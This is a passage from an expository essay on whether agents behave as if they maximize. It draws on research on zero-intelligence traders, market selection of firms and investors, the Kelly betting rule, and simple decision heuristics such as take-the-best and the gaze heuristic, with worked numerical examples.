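Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this in 1993 with a simulated double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers name asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. According to Ladley's review of this research, they compared markets of graduate business students with markets of "zero-intelligence" programs, using twelve traders. The programs made random offers and did not learn, remember or seek profit. In one version, buyers could not bid more than the goods were worth to them, and sellers could not ask for less than their costs. In the other, the programs had no such limits.

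Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the percentage of the largest possible total gains that the traders achieved. The limits alone brought random traders close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of such auctions comes largely from the rules of the market and not from the traders' intelligence or motives.

A smaller market shows how this happens. Two buyers value an item at $100 and $70, and two sellers can each supply one at a cost of $60 and $90. The largest possible gain is $40, from a single trade between the $100 buyer and the $60 seller. Without limits, everyone eventually trades, and the total gain is only $170 − $150 = $20, or 50% of the maximum. With limits, the $70 buyer and the $90 seller can never trade with each other. Suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, each making a new random offer within its limits (up to $200 for sellers), until no more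 trades are possible. The best trade happens first about 86% of the time, because its wide margin leaves the most room for a bid to meet an asking price. Average efficiency is about 93%, even though none of the traders is trying to make money.

Efficiency also depends on details of the auction. In Gode and Sunder's version, each trade cancelled all outstanding offers, so the programs kept making new ones, and later simulations found that how often offers are renewed affects efficiency. Gode and Sunder treated the ban on trading at a loss as a rule enforced by the market, but it is also a simple and rather good heuristic for a trader. The experiment is strong evidence that a group can come close to an optimum without any member maximizing, but weaker evidence about agents who must succeed individually, because total gains can be high even when many traders get poor deals.

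### Are models of heuristics as-if models too?

Behavioural economists, who study how people depart from the maximizing model, often defend their own theories as more realistic. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, reply that many of these theories are as-if models themselves. Prospect theory, the best known of them, was designed to explain choices between gambles that expected utility theory predicts incorrectly. Taken literally, it requires more calculation than expected utility theory, because a person must adjust every probability and every outcome, multiply each pair, and add up the results for every gamble.

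They make a similar complaint about models in which people care about being ahead of or behind others. When participants in an experiment share money equally, economists infer that the participants' utility functions give weight to other people's payoffs, and then use those weights to explain the sharing. This is close to a trivial representation unless the same weights also predict behaviour in other experiments.

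Berg and Gigerenzer argue that economists too often stop at fitting past choices. In one set of 100 pairs of gambles, a later version of prospect theory matched 99% of the majority's choices when researchers fitted its five adjustable parameters to those choices. When they took the parameter values from an earlier study instead, it predicted 75%. The priority heuristic, which has no adjustable parameters, predicted 85%.

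A person using the priority heuristic first compares the worst outcomes of the gambles. If these differ by at least a tenth of the best outcome on offer, she takes the gamble with the better worst outcome. If not, she compares the probabilities of the worst outcomes and then, if these are also close, the best outcomes. Offered $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, she compares worst outcomes of $30 and nothing. The difference is well over $4, a tenth of the best outcome, so she takes the $30, although the gamble is worth $32 on average. The figures are impressive for such a simple rule, but Gigerenzer helped to devise the rule, and the figures cover only what most people chose rather than each person's choices.

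Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that the priority heuristic is an as-if model too. The heuristic is not supposed to apply when one gamble's average payoff is at least twice the other's, so a person would have to calculate both averages to know whether to use it. People are not aware of doing this, or of working out a tenth of the best outcome, which the heuristic also requires. Experiments also contradict the heuristic's assumption that people ignore all outcomes between the best and the worst.

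Moscati doesn't think this makes any of the models bad science. He argues that an imagined mechanism can help researchers organize what they know, work out how to influence choices and repair a model that fails, even if nothing like it happens in anyone's head. Economists explain choices by preferences and psychologists by personality or emotion, and at present nobody can say which of these exist in the mind as described. He compares this to quantum physics, where several incompatible accounts of what physicists can't observe fit what they can. He limits his defence to current decision theory and accepts that better evidence about mental processes could change things.

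Berg and Gigerenzer cite some of that evidence, a 1989 review of studies that traced how people reach decisions. The review found clear evidence of heuristics that let one feature of an option overrule the rest, but it found evidence of weighing and adding only in tasks with few options and few features. Moscati relies heavily on introspection, which is a poor guide to quick or unconscious steps. But he is right that good predictions don't establish how people decide, and this applies to simple rules as much as to utility functions. Someone whose choices match the priority heuristic may be using a different process, so calling her a heuristic agent requires evidence beyond her choices. This problem doesn't arise for Gode and Sunder's programmed traders, because anyone can read the program.

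## Whether competition leaves only maximizers

Gode and Sunder's random traders could stay in the market however little they earned. Real firms leave if they keep losing money, and Friedman's case for treating firms as maximizers depends on this. In *Competition and Selection* (1987), Winter calls the argument an informal "crutch" for standard economic theory. He and other economists have built models of competition to find out when the argument holds.

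### Better than the rivals, or as good as possible?

Three years before Friedman, Armen Alchian published a milder version of the argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He pointed out that a firm facing an uncertain future can't simply pick the action with the highest profit, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. To survive, a firm needs only to make some profit, which it does by being better than its actual competitors, so even the most successful firm may not be maximizing.

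Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of them planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, drivers stranded there will set off again, and the pattern of traffic will change although no driver has changed route. Similarly, a rise in wages can lower the average amount of labour that firms use per unit of capital, even if no manager has adjusted his workforce, because firms that always used a lot of labour now fail more often.

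These predictions are about the direction in which a population of firms will change, so they don't require any firm to be at its optimum, or to have reached it by skill. Alchian cited the mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day, with each pair stopping once the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm may survive for a long time by luck alone. Alchian also expected firms to rely largely on heuristics copied from successful firms, such as a conventional markup on costs.

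Stephen Enke drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian. As Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*, Enke argued in 1951 that active competition will in the long run leave only firms that have optimized "almost or completely", whether by luck or by skill. Friedman took the same view. Their view differs from Alchian's when nobody has tried the best method. Suppose three bakeries can make a loaf for $3.00, $3.20 and $3.50, and an untried method would cost $2.50. Competition may bankrupt the second and third bakeries, but the survivor's costs are 20% higher than they need to be. Enke's conclusion requires someone to try the better method and then take over the market.

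### Satisficing firms that end up maximizing

Enke can be right even if no firm maximizes. *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971) and *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) model industries of firms that follow decision rules. A firm with satisfactory profits keeps its rule and grows by reinvesting its earnings. An unprofitable firm shrinks and searches for a better rule. Under the right conditions, the firms that remain in the long run use the most profitable rule available, so the industry looks as if every firm had calculated it.

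The conditions are demanding. Some firm must already use the best rule or be able to find it by searching. Profitable firms must reinvest and keep the rule that made them profitable. As Blume and Easley note, the model also holds prices fixed and gives all firms access to the same technology, so one kind of firm is the fittest throughout.

Even then, selection can be very slow. Suppose firms using the best rule earn 10% a year on their capital, the others earn 8%, and all of them reinvest everything they earn. If the better firms start with 1% of the industry's capital, they need about 250 years to reach half. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, reviews models in which a weaker strategy that gains an early foothold is never displaced. It also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists from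 one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. The best results then come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

Nelson and Winter noted that the most profitable rule may depend on market conditions, which change as firms grow. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, therefore let prices respond. In their model, a profit-maximizing firm drives out one that doesn't maximize if their owners are equally patient and the maximizer's returns are consistently higher. But growing firms produce more, which changes prices and so changes which technologies are profitable. Even when all the surviving firms maximize, the economy can cycle forever without reaching the state that a theory of maximizing firms predicts. This contrasts with Becker's model, in which disorderly shoppers produced an orderly market.

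### Profit maximizers that fail

The maximizer survives in the cases so far, but it may not when it has so few rivals that its output affects the price. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm can then gain by "spiteful" behaviour, which costs it some profit but costs its rivals more. Suppose two firms make the same product for $10 a unit, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If each makes 30 units, the price is $40, each earns $900, and neither could earn more by changing its own output. If one firm makes 45 while the other still makes 30, the price drops to $25, and the first firm earns $675 while its rival earns $450. The firm that gave up profit will therefore survive if the market has room for only the more profitable of the two.

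Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach a more surprising result without any such rivalry. Their firm has uncertain earnings, keeps some as a reserve, pays the rest to its owners and goes bankrupt if the reserve runs out. They take its profit to be the expected total of its payments to the owners, with later payments counting for less. (If profit meant earnings, the best policy would be never to pay the owners anything.)

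The policy that maximizes profit in this sense sets a ceiling on the firm's reserve. The firm pays out nothing while the reserve is below the ceiling and pays out any excess immediately, because above the ceiling another dollar in reserve is worth less to the owners than a dollar paid to them. Since the reserve never exceeds the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will exhaust it. Such a run is certain to happen eventually, so the firm fails with probability 1.

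A firm that pays out a fixed amount each year, smaller than its average earnings, may survive for ever. If its average earnings are m, their variance is s, its payment is w and its initial reserve is y, then

probability of surviving for ever = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

Consider a firm that earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million. If it starts with a reserve of $5 million and pays out $500,000 a year, its chance of never running out of money is 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 71%.

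Such a firm can still raise money from investors. It only has to offer them the market rate of return, and a firm with unusually good opportunities can do that without maximizing. Dutta and Radner show that if new firms keep arriving, and some of those that get funding follow policies like this, the proportion of profit maximizers among the survivors shrinks towards zero. The one exception they find is that investors will fund only maximizers if anyone can copy the most productive kind of firm immediately and without limit.

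The result concerns the very long run, and a maximizing firm might last for generations before it fails. Its owners wouldn't have made a mistake, since they got the largest expected payments available. The surviving firms are not all maximizing their chance of survival, because a firm trying to do that would pay its owners nothing. Many different policies give a firm some chance of lasting forever, so survival alone does not show that a firm maximizes anything in particular.

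### A gambler who always stakes a fifth

Selection does favour one policy in a simple gambling case. A gambler can repeatedly stake any fraction of her money at even odds, and she wins 60% of the time. Her expected wealth after a round is highest if she stakes everything, which raises it by 20%. If she does this for ten rounds, her expected wealth is more than six times what she started with, but only because she has a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times as much. Otherwise she ends with nothing.

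If she stakes a fraction f each time, her money is multiplied by 1 + f when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. Over many rounds it grows at the rate

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is highest at f = 0.2. The policy of maximizing growth is known as the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. For even-money bets it says to stake the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

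| Stake | Expected gain per round (60% chance) | Long-run growth per round (60% chance) | Long-run growth per round (55% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | −4.4% |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% | −14.3% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | ruin |

If gamblers each stake a different fixed fraction of their money, the one who stakes a fifth will almost certainly end up with nearly all of the group's money. A gambler who overestimates her chance of winning at 80% and applies the Kelly rule to that figure stakes 60% and loses most of her money, although her expected wealth is higher than the first gambler's. Blume and Easley (2008) use similar coin bets in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* to answer economists who had argued that overconfident traders can survive as a group because some of them get very rich.

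A gambler who follows the heuristic "stake a fifth of your wealth" takes no account of the odds. Yet when her chance of winning is 60%, she makes exactly the same choices as someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. The logarithm comes from the way her wealth multiplies from round to round, and need not describe how she feels about money. If a thousand gamblers made separate bets and shared out the total after every round, their luck would largely average out. They would then do best by staking everything, and their money would grow by nearly 20% a round. Sharing changes how the gamblers are rewarded, and therefore which quantity successful gamblers appear to maximize, even though the bets are the same.

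An observer who understands the process can therefore name the utility function before seeing any choices, so the representation is fixed-outcome and not trivial. It may still fail to predict choices in other settings. If the chance of winning falls to 55%, someone maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth would stake 10%, and her wealth would grow by 0.5% a round, while the gambler with the fixed rule would keep staking 20% and roughly break even.

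Selection in changing conditions might favour gamblers who adjust their stakes, but the advantage can be small. Suppose the chance of winning is 60% in half of the rounds and 55% in the rest. The best fixed stake is 15% of wealth, which gives growth of about 1.14% a round. A gambler who learns the odds before every round and adjusts her stake grows her wealth by about 1.27%. If the information costs her more than about 0.13% of her wealth each round, her wealth grows more slowly than that of a gambler who keeps the fixed stake.

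### Which investors survive

In a financial market, traders' own purchases help set the odds. Much of the research on selection among traders assumes that they all maximize expected utility but differ in their beliefs. Most of it concerns complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in a complete market whose total resources stay within fixed limits, who survives depends only on the accuracy of traders' beliefs and their discount factors. A trader's discount factor is the weight she gives to utility in the next period compared with this one, and it measures her patience. Alvaro Sandroni had found in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and some of them have correct expectations, only those traders survive. This happens because traders willingly give up wealth in futures they consider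 very unlikely, and those with wrong beliefs keep finding themselves in such futures.

This is the best theoretical support for Friedman's side, but it is weaker evidence for step 3 than it appears, because all the competitors already maximize expected utility. The market selects among them for accurate beliefs and patience. Assuming that they maximize expected utility also rules out little. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for forecasting the next event from past ones fits some set of initial beliefs, so no series of forecasts can contradict the assumption unless the observer knows something about those beliefs beforehand.

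Patience can also outweigh accuracy. Where the same events have the same chances each period, a trader vanishes unless she has the highest value of

survival index = ln(discount factor) − error,

where the error measures how far her beliefs are from the truth. Suppose rain has a 60% chance each day. The error of a trader who believes it has a 50% chance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. If her discount factor is 0.98, her index is −0.040. A trader who knows the true chance but has a discount factor of 0.95 scores −0.051 and loses nearly everything to her in the long run.

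With logarithmic utility, the winner's best policy is to save 98% of her wealth each day and put half of her savings on rain and half on no rain. A heuristic agent with no beliefs about the weather could follow the same rule and drive out the well-informed maximizer just as surely.

When markets are incomplete, a trader with accurate beliefs can lose out to one with inaccurate beliefs. In one example, two equally patient traders can save only by buying a single asset. One correctly expects it to double her money each period, and the other expects it to triple his. Given their utility function, she saves a quarter of her wealth each period and he saves three-eighths. Because he saves more, her share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 2% after ten periods. If the traders could also bet on whether the asset will double or triple their money, she could profit from his mistake,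 and his share would shrink toward zero instead.

In earlier work, Blume and Easley (1992) let traders use any rules for saving and investing, including rules that no rational trader would choose. Selection then favours traders whose share of total wealth grows fastest. A trader achieves this growth if she saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and divides her savings according to the true probabilities. Her choices fit logarithmic utility. Traders who maximize a different utility function can lose to traders who don't maximize at all.

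In the gambling example, someone who wins 60% of the time and maximizes the expected square root of her wealth stakes about 38% of it each round, and her wealth grows by only 0.1% a round. A second gambler stakes 15% when betting on heads and 25% when betting on tails. This is inconsistent, because both bets win equally often, and someone who knew this and cared only about money would have no reason to stake different amounts. Yet the second gambler's wealth grows by 1.9% a round. If each wins 60 of her first 100 bets, the inconsistent gambler will have 6.6 times her original wealth and the consistent one 1.1 times hers.

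(Attitudes to risk make no difference in the 2006 results because traders there also choose how much to save, and total resources are bounded.)

Simple rules can do well against a wide range of rivals too. Amir and colleagues, whose work Blume and Easley review, studied investors who all reinvest the same proportion of their winnings and whose rules ignore current prices. They found that an investor who divides her money among assets in proportion to their expected relative payoffs takes over the market, unless the other investors' rules, taken together, divide money the same way.

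### Seeds, genes and birds

Natural selection can also favour a policy that looks like a mistake for the individual but helps its lineage grow. Imagine a desert plant whose seeds either germinate or lie dormant. In a wet year, which has a 60% chance, each germinating seed leaves two new seeds, and in a dry year it leaves none. A dormant seed survives in either case. The odds and payoffs are the same as in the gambler's bets. A germinating seed leaves 1.2 seeds on average and a dormant one only 1, but a lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first dry year. A lineage grows fastest if a fifth of its seeds germinate each year.

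Biologists call this bet-hedging. The inherited policy maximizes long-run growth, but most individual seeds fail to maximize their own expected offspring, because a drought hits all of them at once. If each seed had its own independent chance of success, as in the group of gamblers who share their winnings, selection would favour germinating every time.

Selection sometimes can't produce a population made up only of maximizers because of how genes are inherited. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection from malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose that, where malaria is common, people with one copy have the most surviving children, people with none have 90% as many and people with two have 20% as many. The population then settles where about 20% of newborns have one copy, 79% have none and 1% have two. People with one copy can't become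 the whole population because, when both parents have one copy, half of their children on average have either two copies or none.

Individual animals may also maximize over a longer period than the one an observer looks at. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal maximizing its rate of food gain can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and can change its choice between two options when a third appears. This is because an option the animal passes up now may remain or come back later, and because the current options are evidence about what it will find next.

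In a simplified case, a third option can change which of the first two an animal should choose. A bird has ten minutes left before dark. A large piece of food is worth 6 units and takes all ten minutes to eat. A medium piece is worth 4 and takes five minutes. If those are the only options, the bird should eat the large piece. If there is also a small piece, worth 3, which takes five minutes and will still be there afterwards, the bird should eat the medium piece first and then the small one, for a total of 7.

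An observer who recorded only the bird's first choice would see it switch from large to medium when a worse option appeared, which breaks the same kind of consistency rule that the choice of Sen's dinner guest breaks. Real animals do sometimes choose like this, and the observer can't tell from that record alone whether they are making a mistake. If the observer describes the outcome as total food by nightfall, there is no inconsistency. The observer could test that description by removing the small piece as soon as the bird chooses. A bird that keeps track of what will remain should go back to choosing the large piece first if it has learned that the small one will vanish. A bird following a simple rule such as "eat something quick when there is plenty around" will still start with the medium piece, and will go to roost with 4 units instead of 6.

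## Simon's scissors: when a simple rule matches the best policy

The bird's rule of eating something quick when there is plenty around works well in one setting and badly in another, so whether the bird behaves as a maximizer depends on the setting as well as the rule. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, quote Simon's 1990 statement that a pair of scissors shapes human rational behaviour, with one blade being the structure of the task and the other the computing power of the person doing it. Simon and Allen Newell had written in 1972 that a theory covering only one of the two can no more predict behaviour than one blade can cut paper.

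In *A double-edged metaphor*, Petracca (2024) finds three versions of the scissors metaphor in Simon's work. The adaptive version, the best known, explains behaviour by the fit between the two blades. The cognition-driven version explains it mainly by people's mental limits, and the environment-driven version mainly by the task.

These versions differ in what an observer needs to know to predict someone's behaviour. Simon described the perfectly rational person as a "supremely skillful actor" whose behaviour shows what the environment requires and nothing about his own mind. An as-if maximizer is such an actor, so the observer needs to know only her goal and the task. If mental limits drive behaviour, the observer also has to know those limits. On the adaptive version, the goal and the task are enough in some environments but not in others, and the observer has to find out which.

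Petracca (2015) writes in *A tale of paradigm clash* that Simon stressed mental limits when he spoke to economists. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who catalogued systematic errors of judgment, built on that side of his work. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues took up the adaptive side and called it *ecological rationality*, meaning that a rule succeeds because it fits the structure of its environment. They study which rules suit which environments, which someone testing step 3 needs to know.

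### A forager without a utility function

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how simple an organism's choices could be if it only had to stay alive. His organism lives in a maze of branching paths, with food at a few randomly scattered points. It wanders until it sees food, goes straight there and eats. Four numbers describe its situation:

- p, the share of points that have food;
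- d, the number of paths leading on from each point;
- v, the number of moves ahead that it can see;
- H, the number of moves it can make between meals without starving.

The maze determines p and d, and the organism's body determines v and H. Each move brings d^v new points into view. The organism needs up to v moves to reach food it has just spotted, so it must spot some within H − v moves. Therefore

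chance of reaching the next meal = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v).

Suppose that one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism can see three moves ahead and store enough energy for 103 moves. It can then inspect 100,000 points before it is too late, and its chance of starving before the next meal is about 1 in 22,000. Halving its storage to 53 moves would raise that chance to about 1 in 150. Losing one move of sight is much worse:

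| Moves ahead it can see | Chance of reaching the next meal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 99.995% |

Seeing food uses no energy in this model. The foragers in *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* (2022) also wander at random until food comes within range and then head for it, but they burn more energy the further away they can detect it. In the simulations, they live longest with an intermediate range, and slightly extending a very short range shortens their lives. The best range depends only weakly on how far apart the food is, so a forager born with a fixed range could do nearly as well as possible in a variety of places.

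Simon's organism has time to spare. It can see three moves ahead, and on average it spots food after about ten moves and reaches it after about thirteen, an eighth of the moves its stores allow. If it also needs water, which is just as rare, it can look for that in the remaining time. Simon argued that such an organism can attend to its needs one at a time, without working out how much food a drink is worth, because getting one doesn't mean going without the other. He concluded that we don't need to postulate a utility function for it.

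An observer can still easily fit a utility function to the organism if it needs only food. Let reaching the next meal have utility 1 and starving have utility 0. Points out of sight are all equally likely to have food, so no unexplored path is better than another. When the organism sees food, it can't do better than go straight to it. It therefore maximizes its chance of reaching the next meal. This is a fixed-outcome representation, but an organism that always took the leftmost path would have the same one. The observer can use the utility function to predict that the organism will probably eat, but not which way it will go.

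With two needs, the match is no longer exact. Suppose the organism always goes first for whatever it will run out of sooner. It can last five more moves without water and six without food, and it sees food one move west and water three moves east. It goes east and drinks after three moves. The food is now four moves away, so the organism starves on the way. If it had gone west first, it would have eaten after one move and drunk after five, just in time.

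An organism that maximized its chance of survival would have gone west. But an organism with such large stores hardly ever gets into this position, so someone could watch it for a very long time without seeing the two policies differ. If food and water became ten times rarer, emergencies would be common and the difference would soon show. Simon was right that the organism needs no utility function, but an observer who fits one will still predict its choices correctly nearly all the time, as long as food and water stay plentiful.

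In his Nobel lecture, Simon similarly conceded that if aspiration levels keep adjusting to experience, satisficing might in the long run be equivalent to choosing optimally, once search costs are counted.

The lecture also describes a case in which the best policy is itself a simple rule. Simon and three colleagues wanted to help companies plan production when sales fluctuate. The general problem was often too hard to compute, so they assumed all costs were quadratic, meaning roughly that the cost of a deviation grows with its square. Under that assumption, the best plan is a simple linear formula that uses only the average forecast of sales.

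A baker's problem shows how much the rule depends on that assumption. If her cost is the square of the number of loaves by which she misses demand, she should bake the average number demanded, however much demand varies. If instead each loaf she is short costs her $3 and each loaf left over costs $1, she should bake enough to meet demand on 75% of days. That means 110 loaves if demand is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120, and 150 if it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. Average demand is 100 in both cases, so baking the average would be 10 loaves too few in the first and 50 too few in the second. Simon accordingly described his rule as optimal for a simplified world and, at best, satisfactory for the real one.

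### When one reason is enough

Psychologists have worked out exactly when a heuristic called *take-the-best* must agree with a full weighing of the evidence. The heuristic is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on something unknown, such as which of two cities has more people. The person goes through a list of cues, such as whether a city is a capital or has a university, starting with the one she trusts most. She stops at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks, and picks the city that has it. If no cue separates them, she guesses.

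The usual alternative is to give each cue a weight, add up the weights for each city, and choose the city with the higher total. Suppose four yes-or-no cues have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. A city with only the first cue scores 8, which is more than the 7 scored by a city with the other three. Similarly, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. Later cues can never overturn an earlier one, so take-the-best and the weighted sum always agree. The general condition is that each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. Weights that meet this condition are called *noncompensatory*.

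Now let the weights be 5, 4, 3 and 1. A city with only the first cue scores 5, and a city with only the second and third cues scores 7. The second city has the higher weighted sum, but someone using take-the-best picks the first.

Anyone who uses take-the-best with yes-or-no cues is therefore an as-if maximizer of some weighted sum, because an observer can always assign weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1 to the cues in the order she checks them. This holds for the basic rule, but variants of it can choose in cycles, according to a description quoted in *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*. The weighted sum is a fixed-outcome representation, but its weights are chosen to fit her choices and may differ from those that best predict population. She can be perfectly consistent and still misjudge some pairs of cities that a better weighting would get right.

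Take-the-best can still agree with the weighted sum on most pairs of cities when the weights break the condition that guarantees agreement. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 descriptions of a city, and so 120 pairs. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1, take-the-best contradicts the sum in four pairs, and the sum is tied in another four. If all four cues deserve equal weight, take-the-best contradicts the sum in nine pairs, and the sum is tied in 27.

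*Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) found a similar pattern in 51 real datasets on subjects from biology to sports, with 3 to 21 cues each. For every pair of objects, a regression estimated the cue weights from other objects in the same dataset. In the versions with only yes-or-no cues, an average of 17% of the estimated sets of weights were noncompensatory, and in 32 datasets almost none were. Yet the first cue that separated two objects nearly always favored the same object as the full weighted sum.

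| | Original data | Yes-or-no cues only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which one object is at least as good on every cue (average) | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs that the order of the weights is enough to decide (average) | 58% | 87% |
| Pairs in which the first separating cue agrees with the weighted sum (median) | 85% | 96% |
| Accuracy of relying on that cue, relative to the weighted sum (median) | 96% | 100% |

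The first two rows help explain the third. Where one object is at least as good on every cue, almost any sensible rule will choose it. In other pairs, the order of the weights is enough to determine which object has the higher total, whatever their sizes. Suppose one city has the first and third cues and another has the second and fourth. The first cue weighs more than the second and the third more than the fourth, so the first city must have the higher total.

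These results show that a simple rule could imitate the weighted sum, but not that the rules people use actually do. Şimşek took the order of the cues from the regression, and someone who had to work out the order herself might choose a worse one. The medians also hide some failures. In one of the original datasets, relying on the first cue that separated the options was only about half as accurate as the weighted sum.

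### Why ignoring information can help

In another dataset, the single cue was about 11% *more* accurate than the weighted sum. This is possible because the weights are themselves estimates. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explain the success of simple rules with a standard result from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, across all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. *Noise* is whatever no method can predict. A flexible method can have little bias, but it has high variance when data are scarce because it fits chance features of the sample as if they were real patterns.

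Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the normal July temperature in two valleys. The true averages are 20°C and 22°C, and single days vary around them with a standard deviation of 6°C. She has four days of records from each valley. If she averages each valley separately, her estimates have no bias and a variance of 36/4 = 9, so their mean squared error is 9. If she uses the overall average for both valleys, each estimate has a bias of 1°C but a variance of only 36/8 = 4.5, so the mean squared error is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. Ignoring which valley a record came from therefore reduces her error by more than a third, even though that information is relevant. With 100 days from each valley, separate averages are better, with an error of 0.36 compared with 1.18 for the overall average. The two methods do equally well with 18 days from each valley.

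Take-the-best benefits in the same way. It ranks cues by how well each predicts alone and ignores overlaps between them, which are hard to estimate from a few examples. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) found across 63 datasets that people or programs learning simple rules of this kind can make substantial progress from a few examples. Şimşek's earlier results suggest that the bias stays small because the first cue that separates the options usually agrees with the weighted sum.

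Knowing less can even be an advantage. Todd and Gigerenzer describe the *recognition heuristic*, which is to guess that if you have heard of only one of two cities, that city is larger. Suppose a student has heard of five cities out of ten. When she recognizes only one of a pair, that city is larger 80% of the time. She is right 60% of the time when she recognizes both and 50% when she recognizes neither, so she gets 69% of all the pairs right. A student who has heard of all ten, and is also right 60% of the time when she recognizes both, gets only 60%. The heuristic works because people hear more about large cities, and it would be useless for guessing which city has the longer name.

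Such results count against the idea that a maximizer has to use every available fact, but not against maximizing itself, because someone who knew the structure of the problem would know when to ignore a fact. In the forecaster's case, the best compromise between the overall average and the separate averages has an error of about 5.3. This is necessarily better than both simple methods, but barely better than the 5.5 she gets by ignoring the valleys. To find the compromise, she would have to know how different the valleys are, which is part of what she is trying to learn. The heuristic comes close to the best policy without this knowledge, though only in conditions that suit it.

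### Running to catch a ball

Ball catching has long been a common example of a heuristic that replaces a difficult calculation. To predict where a ball will land, a baseball outfielder would have to allow for its speed, direction and spin, as well as for wind and air resistance. Gigerenzer's *gaze heuristic* needs none of this information. Once the ball is in the air, the player fixes his gaze on it, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. Keeping the angle constant brings him closer to the point beneath the ball as it falls, so he is there when it arrives.

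A constant angle is suitable only when the ball is already high. While it is still climbing, the player can use a related rule that the physicist Seville Chapman proposed in 1968. It concerns the tangent of the angle of gaze, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the player. Suppose that the ball is in the air for T seconds and travels horizontally at s metres per second. Without air resistance, its height after t seconds is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from the landing point is s(T − t). For someone standing at the landing point,

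tangent of the angle of gaze = ½gt(T − t) ÷ s(T − t) = gt ÷ 2s,

which rises at a steady rate. For someone standing anywhere else along the ball's path, it doesn't. The following values are for a ball that travels 15 metres in 3 seconds:

| Seconds after the hit | Player 6 m too far forward | Player at the landing point | Player 6 m too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 2.45 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
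| 1.5 | 7.36 | 1.47 | 0.82 |

If the tangent rises faster and faster, the ball is going over the player's head and he should run back. If its rise slows, he should run forward. A player who keeps the tangent rising steadily will reach the ball without working out where it will land.

Researchers have proposed four main heuristics of this type:

- **Optic acceleration cancellation** is the rule just described, which keeps the tangent rising at a steady rate.
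- **Constant bearing angle** tells the player to run so that the ball stays in the same compass direction from him.
- **Generalized optic acceleration cancellation** combines the steady rise with a rule for tracking the ball. If it drifts towards one side of his field of view, he changes his speed to bring it back.
- **Linear optical trajectory** tells him to run so that the ball seems to climb along a straight line, which controls its upward and sideways movement together.

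Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), asked what an ideal catcher would do instead. Their simulated catcher chooses how hard to run, in which direction, and where to look. It can't see the ball perfectly, and its view is worse when the ball is far away or off to one side. It also runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At each moment it plans the rest of its run so as to minimize

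cost = w₀ × (final distance from the ball)² + w₁ × final uncertainty + w₂ × uncertainty along the way + effort,

where the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ say how much each term matters. Uncertainty means the spread of the catcher's estimates of where things are, including the ball and itself. The catcher takes the first step of its plan, looks again and makes a new plan.

The researchers copied the conditions of an earlier experiment with people, in which a ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from where it would land. The simulated catcher kept its eyes on the ball and ran along a curve, as people do. The tangent of its angle of gaze rose steadily, the bearing of the ball stayed within about 5 degrees, and the other two heuristics also described its run well. All four heuristics fit the simulated catcher about as closely as they had fit the human catchers, even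 when the researchers doubled all the distances, although the simulated catcher was not following any of them.

Their next ball flew over the catcher's head, too fast for the catcher to reach by running backwards or sideways. The catcher turned its back on the ball, sprinted, and turned round near the landing point to track the end of the flight. None of the four heuristics describes this run, even after the catcher turned to watch the ball again. Belousov and colleagues note that the heuristics were never meant to describe such a run.

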